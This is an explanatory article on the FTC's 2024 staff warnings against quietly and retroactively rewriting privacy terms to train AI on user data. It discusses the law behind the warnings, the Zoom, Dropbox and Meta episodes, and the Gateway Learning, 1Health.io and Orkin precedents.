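# The FTC's 2024 warnings to AI companies about changing their terms to train on user data

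## What the two FTC posts said and the law behind them

On February 13, 2024, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned companies that it may be illegal to quietly rewrite their terms of service so they can train artificial intelligence (AI) on data they have already collected from users. The FTC enforces federal consumer protection law and helps enforce antitrust law. The warning appeared on the agency's Technology Blog in a post whose title began *AI (and other) Companies*. In an earlier post, *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments*, published on January 9, FTC staff told firms that host AI models for others that they are legally bound by any promises they have made about their customers' data.

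In both posts, FTC staff explained how they thought a 1914 statute applied to AI companies. The posts are not regulations, and they are hard to understand without knowing the statute.

### Section 5

The FTC has authority over most American commerce, though it lists exceptions that include banks, insurers, non-profits and airlines. Its basic legal tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act. The original text banned only "unfair methods of competition", meaning unfair conduct toward rivals. In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which protected consumers in their own right. Congress kept these phrases general on purpose because any list of bad practices would soon go out of date, as the FTC (1980) explained in a letter to two senators. Section 5 therefore doesn't mention privacy policies or AI, and the two posts rely on how the agency and the courts have interpreted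 its general words.

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement sent to Congress. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, which means likely to affect what they choose or do. A standard example is bait and switch, in which a shop advertises a bargain it has no real intention of selling. The agency does not have to show that anyone was fooled. It also presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that businesses advertise what they think customers care about. That presumption would help the agency considerably against a company that had advertised "we never train on your files". Fine print may not rescue a misleading claim. But a company is not responsible for every silly misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, an old example that the statement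 borrows.

A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false statement. Under the statutory test, which the FTC (2025) quotes in an overview of its powers, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. In one case in the 1980 letter, repairmen took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. The FTC wrote that substantial injury is usually financial and that a small harm to a large number of people can qualify, but that emotional upset ordinarily does not. This requirement is hard to apply to AI training, because users may lose control of their own words without losing money. FTC staff did not work through the three parts of the test for a training case in either post.

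A material change to a company's data practices is one important enough to affect consumers' decisions. A retroactive change applies a new policy to data the company collected under an earlier one.

### Why companies want the data they already hold

AI models need large amounts of data, and FTC staff called user bases the "readiest source" for companies developing AI products. A National Law Review article by lawyers said many companies had a trove of customer data and were realizing what it could be worth for training. But the article cautioned that using the data in ways not allowed by the privacy policy in force when users provided it could be a problem.

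Reusing customers' data doesn't always harm them. While the FTC was preparing *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change* (2012), its report on good privacy practice, Facebook gave the example of Netflix, which first collected subscribers' film preferences to send them the right videos and later used the same information to build its recommendations. The Commission accepted that companies need some flexibility for new uses of this kind. The dispute over AI training is about how a company makes the change from the old use to the new one.

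### The January post

FTC staff addressed the January post to what they called "model-as-a-service" companies. These companies develop and host AI models and let others use them through an on-screen interface or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another). A hotel or bank, for example, can rent a language model from such a company to run its customer service chatbot. The business may then send the model internal documents and its customers' personal details. Staff pointed out that the host could also use a client's API activity to infer how large the client is and how fast it is growing.

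Staff wrote that these firms have a "continuous appetite for data" because they want to develop new models, fit models to particular customers and refine existing ones. This can conflict with their duty to protect the data. A firm that has promised not to use customer data for secret purposes, such as training or updating its models, may be liable if it does, "be it directly or through workarounds". Staff gave no example of a workaround. One might be training on summaries of customers' chat logs instead of the logs themselves, though that is a guess.

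A company's promises count wherever it makes them, including in terms of service, promotional materials and listings on online marketplaces. Staff linked to the FTC's cases against GoodRx and BetterHelp as precedents. According to the agency, these two health services disclosed people's data for advertising after assuring them that it would stay private. GoodRx gave the assurance in its privacy policy and BetterHelp gave it during registration. Compliance can be difficult for a large company because the people who write the marketing copy are rarely the people who assemble the training data. *Need A Reminder About AI Privacy Compliance* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises departments to coordinate on privacy representations as part of developing a model.

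In the most demanding passage, staff wrote that companies risk breaking the law if they keep or use consumer data for new purposes without "clear and conspicuous notice" and "affirmative express consent". Their examples of failing to do this were changing the terms surreptitiously and burying a disclosure behind hyperlinks, in legalese or in fine print. Affirmative express consent means that the user clearly agrees, or opts in, rather than staying silent or continuing to use the service. The post doesn't define the phrase, but the FTC's *Decision and Order* in its 2023 case against the genetic testing company 1Health.io does so at length. Consent there must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must follow a disclosure that is separate from the privacy policy and the terms of service and, online, "unavoidable". Closing a pop-up does not count as agreement, and neither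 does a click obtained through an interface whose design undermines the user's choice. The order binds only 1Health.io, and the definition concerns sharing information with third parties, so it is only a guide to what the agency means by the phrase.

The law may not require an opt-in before every such change, although the January wording might suggest that it does. In 2012 the FTC urged companies to obtain affirmative express consent before using data in a "materially different manner" than they had claimed when they collected it. But it offered this as best practice and added that its recommendations were not a template for enforcement where they went beyond existing law. In January, FTC staff wrote only that companies without such consent run a risk.

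Staff also warned that leaving out a fact can expose a company to the same kind of enforcement as an outright false statement. Their example was a photo app, Everalbum, whose developer said that it applied facial recognition only to users who had switched the feature on, but omitted that this was true only in some jurisdictions. Under the 1983 statement, an omission is deceptive only if people need the missing fact to avoid being misled by a claim, a practice or a reasonable expectation. An AI service that has never said anything about training may therefore have a better defence than one that advertises confidentiality without mentioning training, although a user who uploads confidential files could still argue that they reasonably expected confidentiality.

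Staff also wrote that broken promises about data can harm competition, because a dishonest company may lure customers with a false promise, lock them in and get ahead of honest rivals. A host that takes competitively significant information from its business customers may also be using an unfair method of competition, which Section 5 prohibits separately from deceptive and unfair practices. For example, if an online shop runs its chatbot on a model from a firm that also sells goods online, the firm could learn from the shop's traffic which products are becoming popular. The theory is plausible but less well supported than the rest of the post. Staff cited enforcement cases for the consumer claims, but for this one they cited a comment that the FTC had filed with the Copyright Office and the agency's own policy statement on unfair methods of competition.

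The most serious threat was that a company could lose a model it had trained by breaking its promises about user data. The FTC had previously required businesses that obtained consumer data unlawfully to delete products built with it, including models and algorithms, and FTC staff linked to the 2023 case over children's voice recordings on Amazon's Alexa.

### The February post

In February, staff narrowed the subject to changes in privacy policies. They wrote that companies developing AI products face a potential conflict of interest, because they have strong business reasons to feed user data into their products but have already committed to protecting it. Some might be tempted to resolve the conflict by changing their privacy policies, and some might do so quietly to avoid a backlash from users.

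In the central sentence, FTC staff wrote that it "may be unfair or deceptive" for a company to adopt looser data practices, such as sharing data with third parties or using it for AI training, and to tell consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. This wouldn't cover a company that announced the change prominently and applied it only to data collected afterward. Later in the post, staff wrote, without the "may", that a business that collects data under one set of privacy commitments "cannot then unilaterally renege on those commitments". In support, they cited the FTC's cases against Gateway Learning in 2004 and 1Health.io in 2023, which were both about sharing data with third parties, not training a model.

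Lawyers read the post as treating AI training as a material change. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024) gives this reading and says that just posting an updated policy, as companies have long done, may not give consumers enough notice, depending on what has changed.

Staff also observed that some features of digital markets make it hard for users to switch services. A company can draw people in with privacy commitments and then back out, leaving them without recourse. Staff did not tie this to a legal test, but it bears directly on unfairness. The agency normally expects consumers to protect themselves by shopping around, and an injury they could reasonably have avoided is not unfair. A company's argument that users could have avoided the injury is weaker if they cannot easily leave. For data the company already holds,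 the argument is weak even if leaving is easy, because closing an account does not undo past training.

The post ends with a pun about "artificial consent" and a promise of more enforcement against companies that rewrite their policies "to allow themselves free rein to use consumer data for product development", a phrase broad enough to cover much besides AI. The tone was tough, but VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* pointed out that the warning came late, citing a change Google had made in July 2023.

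### How far the two posts agree

The January post addressed firms that host models and covered the data of all their users, including, according to a footnote, small businesses and enterprise users as well as consumers. The February post addressed "AI (and other) Companies", in practice any company with a user base and a privacy policy, but it discussed only consumers' data and left out the competition argument.

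The January post is more specific about what a company should do, naming conspicuous notice and an opt-in. In the February post, staff condemned quiet, one-sided changes but did not say what would have been good enough. If a company emails every user a plain explanation, waits sixty days and treats continued use as acceptance, it has given notice by the January standard but has not obtained affirmative express consent. It is hard to say whether the company would satisfy the February post, because the change is hardly surreptitious but may still be unilateral.

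Both posts are also mainly about companies that go back on their commitments, so they apply less to a company that commits to very little. The FTC had noticed this problem in 2012, when it wrote that companies have an incentive to make promises vague enough to permit "virtually anything" with consumer data.

### What force the posts have

*FTC on Models as a Service*, a law firm blog post by Libbie Canter, describes the January post as "not legally binding". The February post isn't binding either. Both came from the Office of Technology, working with the bureaus for competition and consumer protection in January and with the Division of Privacy and Identity Protection in February. Both end by thanking named staff members, three of whom worked on both, and no commissioner signed either. According to the FTC, even guidance that the Commission itself issues does not have the force of law, and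 a staff post ranks below such guidance.

To create a binding rule on the subject, the FTC would have to show reason to believe that the practice is prevalent and give interested parties a chance at informal hearings. Companies that knowingly broke the rule would then face civil penalties. A blog post does not expose companies to such penalties, even if it puts market participants "on notice". The FTC can sometimes collect penalties from a company that was not a party to an earlier case, but it explains that it first needs a litigated decision that the practice is unlawful, and then proof that the company actually knew it was unlawful. Neither post accuses any AI developer of unlawfully rewriting its terms.

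The posts show how the people who prepare the agency's cases read existing law. The title of a second client alert, Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024), is a fair summary of that reading. The posts create no new duties, but a company that ignores this reading would have trouble claiming surprise if the agency filed a complaint.

Such signals depend on who runs the agency. In 2025 the FTC took down at least three other AI-related posts by the staff of Lina Khan, who chaired it when both warnings appeared, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. The removals did not change Section 5, and the Commission's new leadership still applies it to AI companies. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) invited public comment on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that manipulate their systems' behaviour against consumers' reasonable expectations. The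 Commission repeated there that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and relied on the familiar test for deception, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). That proposal concerns what AI systems produce, so for training on user data, the two staff posts have to be read alongside the cases they cite and the changes of terms that prompted them.

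## How companies opened user data to AI training

Reporters, not FTC staff, linked the February post to particular AI companies. VentureBeat tied the warning to Zoom, Google and Adobe, citing events from the summer of 2023. The January post has a more direct link to events because staff cited reports of chatbots leaking data and Willison's *The AI trust crisis* (2023), an essay about a dispute at Dropbox, in its notes.

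These companies opened user data to AI training in different ways. A company can add a new permission to its terms and apply it to data it already has, or it can spell out a use that an older, broader clause arguably allowed. It can also add a setting that is on by default, or train on the data without telling users first. The FTC's February post is aimed mainly at companies that apply new permissions to old data, and Zoom looked like a clear example to its critics.

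### Zoom

In March 2023 the videoconferencing company Zoom changed the terms of service for its online customers. Section 10.2 of the new terms covered "service generated data", meaning telemetry, product usage and diagnostic data, or roughly how people use the software. Zoom reserved the right to use this data for machine learning and AI, including the "training and tuning of algorithms and models" (CIO Dive, 2023). Section 10.4 covered "customer content", such as uploaded files, documents and transcripts. Zoom took a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable, and transferable license" to this content for purposes that included AI and training (The Markup, 2023). The licence over customer content was more worrying because a transcript of what someone told their doctor is far more sensitive than a record that their video froze.

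The change drew little attention for about five months. On Sunday, August 6, the technology site Stack Diary reported it, and by that evening Zoom's chief operating officer was answering angry users on the forum Hacker News, according to The Record's *Zoom amends terms of service after pushback on using calls* (2023). Stack Diary's article conflated the two clauses. A passage quoted by the technology blogger Heer in *Zoom’s Machine Learning Backlash* uses the clause on service generated data to conclude that Zoom could train on customer content with no opt-out, though Section 10.4 would have supported that conclusion better.

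Zoom then rewrote the terms twice in one week. On August 7 it added a promise not to use "audio, video or chat Customer Content" to train its AI models "without your consent". In a blog post the same day, Smita Hashim of Zoom wrote that the company collected content only from customers who agreed to share it when they enabled two new AI features, a meeting summariser and a tool for drafting chat messages. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that these customers could opt out later and that their meetings would not be used to train any outside company's models.

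The August 7 promise left out uploaded files and documents, which section 10.4 also covered, and did not define consent. David Brody, who leads the Digital Justice Initiative at a legal advocacy group, told The Record that consent can sometimes just mean agreeing to the terms of service. By that definition, the promise changed nothing, because every customer had already agreed to the terms.

Account owners and administrators decided whether to enable Zoom's AI features, and everyone else in the meeting got a notice, so the person who consented was also not always the person speaking. Engadget's *Zoom now says it won’t use any customer content for AI training* pointed out that people seemed to consent just by acknowledging a pop-up and joining a meeting, perhaps one their job required. That probably falls well short of the affirmative express consent that FTC staff described five months later.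 The blog FunnyMonkey objected that Zoom had put the opt-in only in its software, not in its terms. A company can redesign a settings screen without telling anyone, and a blog post with screenshots doesn't change what the contract allows.

On August 11 Zoom removed the exception that allowed training with customers' consent. Zoom (2023) promised not to use customers' audio, video, chat, screen sharing, attachments or similar content, such as poll results and whiteboards, to train its own or anyone else's AI models. The promise does not mention telemetry. Zoom also said its online terms did not apply to customers who bought directly from the company, including enterprise, education and healthcare customers, who had separate contracts. The disputed clauses therefore probably never covered many of the most sensitive calls, though they might have covered those of a small clinic that signed up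 online.

None of these reports found that Zoom had trained a model on calls without permission. The dispute was about what the terms allowed. The security technologist Schneier (2023), in *Zoom Can Spy on Your Calls and Use the Conversation*, argued that even the company's assurances meant little because it could change its terms at any time. The FTC posts partly answer this objection. If the staff's reading of the law is right, Zoom's new promise protects calls collected while it was in force, even if Zoom later changes its terms, and the company was more constrained at the end of August 2023 than before.

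### Did Zoom already have the right?

Katie Gardner, a partner at the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, told VentureBeat that many AI-related updates to companies' terms only make explicit what the companies were already entitled to do. Companies update their terms all the time, she said, and California's privacy law requires them to update their privacy policies every year. She said a company must notify users of a material change if it wants to enforce that change against them, so if Zoom acted quietly, it was probably because the change wasn't material.

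Zoom's own explanation fits this account. In her first blog post, which Heer quotes, Hashim wrote that the March change was meant "to be more transparent" about how the company used content and who owned it. An older licence to run and improve the service could also plausibly have covered some training.

But a company's silence about a change is weak evidence that the change was immaterial. The company might also keep quiet because the change is material and likely to cause trouble, the motive FTC staff described in February. To show that Zoom already had the right, one would need to compare the March terms with the ones they replaced, and Gardner did not quote the older wording.

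Even a clear match would not settle whether the change was material, because someone who did not mind a licence to improve the service might well object to one for training AI. The backlash suggests that many people did object, although some of their anger was about what Zoom might do rather than anything it had done. Zoom's quick retreat is also ambiguous, since the company may have been losing customers over the permission or may never have planned to use it. Gardner is probably right about many routine updates, but her account of Zoom is unproven.

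### Google, Adobe and Spotify

In July 2023 Google updated its privacy policy to let it use public data to improve its AI models. This does not closely match what FTC staff described, because they were concerned with promises a company had made to its own users. Public data can come from people who have never had a Google account, so a notice to account holders would not reach them.

Adobe's case is closer to training first and telling people later. Contributors to Adobe Stock, an image marketplace, were upset in June 2023 that Adobe had not told them it was training its image generator, Firefly, on their uploads. One UK contributor told VentureBeat that they did not recall an email about any change. Adobe may still have sent one, and the licence contributors had accepted may already have allowed the training. But timing matters here in a way it did not for Zoom, because contributors can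 withdraw their pictures in time only if they hear about the training in advance.

In the same week as the FTC's February post, Spotify's audiobook platform for independent authors, Findaway Voices, announced new terms that would take effect on March 15, 2024. Authors had advance notice, but they worried that the wording would allow AI training on their narration. Within hours, Spotify acknowledged the "confusion and concern" and said it was working on clarifications.

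### Dropbox

In December 2023, some customers of the file storage company Dropbox found a setting called "Third-party AI" that was already switched on. Willison, a software developer, had never touched the setting but found it on in his account. According to the text beside it, Dropbox's partners never used customers' data to train their internal models and deleted it within 30 days. Many people still concluded that Dropbox was giving their private files to OpenAI, its only third-party AI partner, as training data.

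Dropbox denied this. Its chief executive, Drew Houston, said the setting only made AI features available and that files went to OpenAI only when a customer used one, The Stack reported. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, had publicly asked whether he had agreed to this and tagged a European data regulator. He later apologised for drawing the wrong conclusion. Houston accepted that any confusion was "on us".

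Some of the confusion came from the word "consent". Dropbox had promised elsewhere not to train AI on customer data without consent, so customers who found an AI setting already switched on could reasonably wonder whether they had just given it. Willison thought they had not, and blamed the confusion on unclear wording and the vagueness of "consent" when everyone accepts terms they haven't read. He thought a deeper problem was that people no longer believed AI companies' denials and could not check them, because the companies did not disclose their training data.

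### Anthropic and the Stanford study

Until September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trained on a user's chats only if the user had "explicitly opted in". In August 2025 it announced that it would start training on chats unless the user opted out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the change and reports that Anthropic keeps chats for thirty days if a user opts out and for five years otherwise.

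Anthropic announced its change in advance, unlike Zoom. Under the February post, the most important question would be whether the new default applied to conversations that users had typed under the old opt-in promise. King and colleagues do not say whether it did. If it covered only later chats, the change was not retroactive.

The Stanford University researchers wanted to know how developers use their customers' chats. They studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six US members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. They collected 28 documents, starting from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and following links to the policies and help pages that covered its chatbot. They coded the text by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding.

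After Anthropic's switch, all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, while business customers' chats were generally excluded by default. Four of the six also appeared to train on children's chats, and Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, however, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot's interface. They are also inconsistent about Google, listing an opt-out in a table but writing in the text that the company offers no clear way to opt out. And a privacy policy shows what a company has reserved the right to do, which may be more than it does.

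For nearly every company, King and colleagues found practices described in a secondary policy or help page that were missing from the main privacy policy. They had to read six documents for OpenAI. They note that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to secondary ones. A company could therefore change how it trains on chats by editing only a secondary policy, without emailing customers.

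### How the policies change over time

For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used archived web pages to collect 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supporting documents from 11 AI developers in five countries, up to August 2025. They left out Google's and Meta's main policies, which cover far more than AI. A program compared each version with the next and found 3,463 sentence-level edits, which two of the researchers sorted by subject.

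Developers often edited their policies around the time of product launches. In December 2023, around the time of a launch, the French developer Mistral replaced a statement that it "does not collect private or customer data" with a description of the data it did collect. The change was not necessarily retroactive, because if the old statement was true, Mistral had no customer data to repurpose. Regulatory action against a particular company also seemed to have an effect. OpenAI added explanations about model training a month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. A general US executive order on AI later that year had little visible effect on American developers' policies. Tao and colleagues caution that the timing does not prove that these events caused the edits.

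Tao and colleagues also found that developers were widening the range of data they used for training, often by adding publicly available information from the internet. Some edits were small, as when Mistral in May 2025 deleted a sentence promising "commercially reasonable efforts" to remove identifying details from data before training on it. Few users are likely to notice such a change. The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54 percent longer than ordinary software policies in 2019, and in 2025 about three quarters of their sentences contained a vague word such as "might". The researchers also cite another group's survey of 211 chatbot users, in which only 7 percent had opted out of training.

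### Meta's terms for business accounts

In October 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried to extend its rights to data outside its own platforms. New commercial terms, due to take effect on October 30, would have let it collect content from websites associated with business accounts and use "any content" from those sites to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products, according to Cole (2026), in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*. This would presumably have included a newspaper's whole online archive. Meta gave businesses some notice by posting a preview of the terms, but Heer (2026), in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, could find no way to refuse them except deleting the account.

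The journalism site Nieman Lab reported on the terms on October 15. The next day Meta removed the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to "advertising and business products". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, wrote that the aim was to get accurate information about products for sale, not to scrape news sites. Lawyers told Nieman Lab that the revised terms still allowed broad scraping and might override robots.txt files, which websites use to tell automated crawlers to stay away (Heer, 2026, *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*).

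Meta postponed the terms to November 20 and then, by November 5, paused them indefinitely, according to *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026). By then, courts in Norway and Brazil had issued preliminary injunctions against the terms. The UK's competition regulator had opened an investigation into whether the terms unfairly harmed publishers (CMA, 2026), and two US senators, one from each party, had asked Meta to withdraw them.

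The clause differed from the change FTC staff described in February because it concerned businesses' websites, not data that consumers had given Meta under an earlier promise. Meta's ordinary users were already in a weaker position than the publishers. Meta could train AI models on users' public Facebook and Instagram posts whether or not the new terms took effect (The Free Speech Center, *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*, 2026).

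## Why a retroactive change can break the law

In the February post, FTC staff applied the Gateway Learning and 1Health.io data-sharing cases to AI by analogy. If a company cannot apply a new sharing policy to old data without asking users, it arguably cannot apply a new training policy that way either.

### Gateway Learning

Gateway sold its "Hooked on Phonics" reading and maths courses to parents through its website. It promised in its privacy policy not to "sell, rent or loan" personal information without a customer's explicit consent, and not to give anyone personal information about children under 13. It also promised to notify customers of material changes, on the site or by email, and to let them opt out.

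According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp*, Gateway began renting out customers' details in April 2003, while those promises were still on its site. Marketers received parents' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with their children's gender and age range. On June 20 Gateway posted a new policy that allowed it to give contact details to "reputable companies" unless customers objected. The FTC alleged that Gateway did nothing to point out the change and kept renting out information it had collected under the old policy. Gateway suspended the rentals around July 1, having earned about $4,608 from them.

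The FTC brought three charges against Gateway. The first was that its broken promises about renting data and about children were deceptive. This charge did not depend on the new policy, because the rentals had started about two months before it. The second was that applying the new policy to old data was unfair, although Gateway did so for only about eleven days. The third was that failing to announce the change was deceptive, because Gateway had promised to notify customers. A company that had never promised notice would not face this third charge.

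The unfairness charge matters most for AI training because it treats the retroactive change as a wrong in itself. The charge also required the FTC to identify an injury, and the agency's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* cited unwanted direct mail and telemarketing calls.

Gateway settled in 2004 without admitting a violation. The FTC described the case as its first over a material change to a privacy policy. Howard Beales, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Under the order, Gateway needed customers' opt-in consent to share anything it had collected on the site before June 20, 2003, or to apply future material changes in its policy to data it had already collected. Gateway also had to give up the $4,608.

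### 1Health.io

1Health.io, formerly called Vitagene, used customers' DNA to write reports on their health and ancestry. Until April 2020, its privacy policy allowed it to share personal information only for narrow purposes, such as with a customer's doctor or a testing lab. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc*, the company posted new policies in April and December 2020 that allowed much wider sharing, including with supermarket chains and supplement makers that wanted to sell to its customers. The new policies applied to all customers, including those who had bought from the company only before the change.

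1Health's old policy had reserved the right to make changes and said, in capital letters, that any use of the service afterwards would count as agreement. The FTC still alleged that the retroactive change was unfair. Even on its own terms, the clause couldn't bind someone who bought a test in 2018 and never used the service again. 1Health had also promised to announce changes either by posting the revised policy or through the service, and it did post the revised policy. That may be why the FTC did not also charge it with failing to notify customers, as it had charged Gateway.

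The FTC acknowledged that 1Health had not yet started the wider sharing, but objected that the company "could do so at any time without further notice to consumers". It argued that unauthorised access to health and genetic data can lead to discrimination, financial loss or damage to someone's reputation. Section 5 covers practices that are likely to cause injury, so the agency doesn't have to wait for the harm. But this case stretches the theory a long way, because 1Health would have had to start sharing the data and someone would have had to misuse it before anyone suffered discrimination.

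The law firm WilmerHale's blog post *FTC Announces Enforcement Action Against 1Health.io for Inadequate Protection of Genetic Data* (2023) presents the unfairness charge as part of the FTC's expanding use of that label, and says the agency had historically treated retroactive changes as potentially deceptive. That history is incomplete, since the FTC had called Gateway's retroactive change unfair 19 years earlier. The FTC took a bigger step by charging 1Health.io before the company had used its new permission.

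1Health settled in 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's order requires the company to get affirmative express consent before disclosing health information to third parties, with exceptions for labs and some others. Any buyer of the business must also agree to seek customers' consent before applying a materially different policy to their old health data. 1Health paid $75,000, which the FTC intended to use for refunds. The settlement also covered other charges, including misleading claims about security, so the amount is a poor guide to what a retroactive change alone would cost a company. 1Health had left the health and genetic information of more than 2,600 people publicly accessible online.

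The 1Health case is a problem for a company in Zoom's position in early August 2023, when its terms seemed to permit training on customers' calls and its executives said it wasn't happening. Under the FTC's theory in 1Health, terms that permit training on data collected earlier can be unlawful even before the company uses that data. The executives' denial still helps the company because it makes injury less likely. A promise not to train in the future would help more than a statement about current practice, because breaking the promise could be deceptive. The FTC would also find it harder to show likely injury from most files and calls than from DNA.

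### The closest court ruling

Because both companies settled, no judge decided whether the FTC's unfairness theory was right. The closest court ruling is *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988), in which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered contracts that the pest control company Orkin had sold between 1966 and 1975. Customers who paid a fixed annual fee got a guarantee against termites for the lifetime of the building.

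In 1980 Orkin began telling about 207,000 of these customers that their fees were going up, by 40 percent or to a minimum of $25, whichever was greater. In a memo written beforehand, its president had listed as one of the cons that longer-serving employees "might feel that we are going back on our word". The FTC charged that the one-sided change was unfair, without alleging deception. It ordered the company in *In the Matter of Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc* (1986) to restore the old fees and notify the customers affected.

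The court upheld the order. It ruled that a company can act unfairly without deceiving anyone and that small losses to many customers can add up to substantial injury. Orkin's claim that it had relied on its lawyers in good faith did not matter, because the test concerns harm to consumers, not the company's state of mind. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1989, according to a Lumen Learning course text. FTC staff have since cited Orkin and Gateway to support the principle that a company needs consent before using old data in a way materially different from what it promised.

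The Orkin ruling supports the idea that a company cannot change a deal on its own, but it doesn't settle whether that applies to privacy policies. Orkin's customers lost more than $7 million over four years, while users of a free app may lose no money. Orkin's contracts also had no clause allowing a general fee increase, whereas companies often reserve the right to change their privacy policies. And the judges gave the Commission "some deference" on what counts as unfair, which another court might not do.

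### A note-taking app

Suppose a company runs a note-taking app and promises, "We will never use your notes to train AI." It also promises to email users about any material change to its policy. Two years later it edits the policy to allow training, emails nobody, and trains a model on every note in its users' accounts.

The FTC would have a strong case that the company broke its promise. The promise was explicit, so the agency would presume it mattered to users. The company could reply that it kept the promise while it was in the policy, which Gateway could not say about its earliest rentals because they began before it changed its policy. But someone who reads "never" while typing a note would naturally take it to cover that note permanently. The charge of failing to notify users would also be strong, because the company promised an email and didn't send one. Unfairness would be harder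 to prove, because the FTC would have to show that the training caused or was likely to cause substantial injury.

If the company trains only on notes that users write after the new policy takes effect, the change is not retroactive and the unfairness charge is much weaker. In a 2009 report on online advertising, FTC staff said that prominent notice and an opt-out might be enough for changes of this kind, depending on the circumstances. This company offered neither, so it could still face a deception charge over the missing email and over users who kept writing notes because they relied on the old promise. The case would be weak if the company had announced the change properly. The company would still have to separate old notes from new ones, which is difficult when someone adds a line today to a note they started three years ago.

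If the old policy said nothing about AI but allowed the company to use notes for "improving our services", there is no explicit promise to break. Gardner's argument that companies often just spell out rights they already have is strongest in this case. The result probably depends on what the company builds. A model that improves search inside the app plausibly fits the old wording, but a general chatbot sold to other businesses fits it badly, and the FTC would have a reasonable case. 1Health's old policy allowed some sharing with contractors to help "improve its services", but the FTC still treated sharing for other companies' marketing as a material change.

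If the company posts terms that allow training but never trains on user data, it has not broken its promise about training. The FTC could still charge it with failing to send the promised email. An unfairness charge would depend almost entirely on 1Health and would be weaker than in that case, because notes vary in sensitivity, from shopping lists to medical diaries. Without the promise of an email, the FTC would have little basis for a case.

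### Notice and an opt-out

The hardest case is one in which the company emails every user a plain explanation before training on old notes and offers an opt-out that works. The company could no longer be accused of failing to notify users, but its earlier promise never to train on their notes would still be a problem. It would also still be unclear whether a user who doesn't respond has consented.

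The FTC has repeatedly asked for an opt-in for old data. Gateway's own policy had offered only an opt-out, but the order required an opt-in. Visa wrote to the agency because federal financial privacy rules let a bank share customers' information with outside companies after giving customers notice and a chance to opt out. It asked the Commission to clarify that the stricter standard did not apply to such sharing. The FTC (2004) replied that its order did not alter those rules and that an opt-in was "appropriate under these circumstances". The agency was defending a remedy for one company and did not state that every company needs an opt-in.

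The FTC's 2012 case against Facebook shows that notice alone may not be enough to make a retroactive change lawful. According to the complaint, reprinted in the *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, Facebook made some profile information public in December 2009 and overrode users' earlier choices to restrict it. About 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile information. Every user had to click through several pages of notice, which promised "more control", but the FTC alleged that those pages did not adequately disclose that the old choices would stop working. It charged Facebook with deception, and with unfairness for applying the change to existing information without informed consent.

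During the settlement process, a member of the public suggested requiring Facebook to give 30 days' notice of privacy policy changes. The Commission replied, in letters collected as *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012), that its order "goes further than requiring advance notice alone" because it required users' affirmative express consent before Facebook shared information more broadly than their settings allowed. This settlement also produced no court ruling. Facebook expressly denied liability, and the FTC reported that Commissioner Rosch dissented, partly because he questioned whether a settlement that included this denial was in the public interest.

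Some accounts state the rule more firmly than this record supports. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) says in its title that retroactive updates "Require Consent". Samuel Levine, who led the FTC's consumer protection bureau during the 1Health case, said in the FTC's announcement that the law prohibits companies from "unilaterally" applying material changes to data they already hold. But a company that offers a real opt-out can argue that it isn't acting unilaterally.

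It can also argue that users could reasonably have avoided the injury, which would defeat an unfairness charge. Orkin cancelled the increase for some customers who complained, but the court agreed that this gave customers no real way to avoid the increase, because Orkin had not told the rest that relief was available. A clear email would fix that fault, but many people ignore such emails, and their silence is poor evidence that they agree. On the FTC's account, Gateway, 1Health and Facebook did not give clear notice and a working opt-out, so those cases don't settle whether a change with both would be lawful. The FTC would probably object to such a change, especially given the word "never", but a court might reject an unfairness charge.

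### Clauses that reserve the right to change the terms

The note-taking company might also point to a clause allowing it to change its policy at any time. Orkin gives this argument some support. The court agreed that customers could not have avoided the fee increase partly because nothing in their contracts warned them of it, whereas a clause like this gives users at least some warning.

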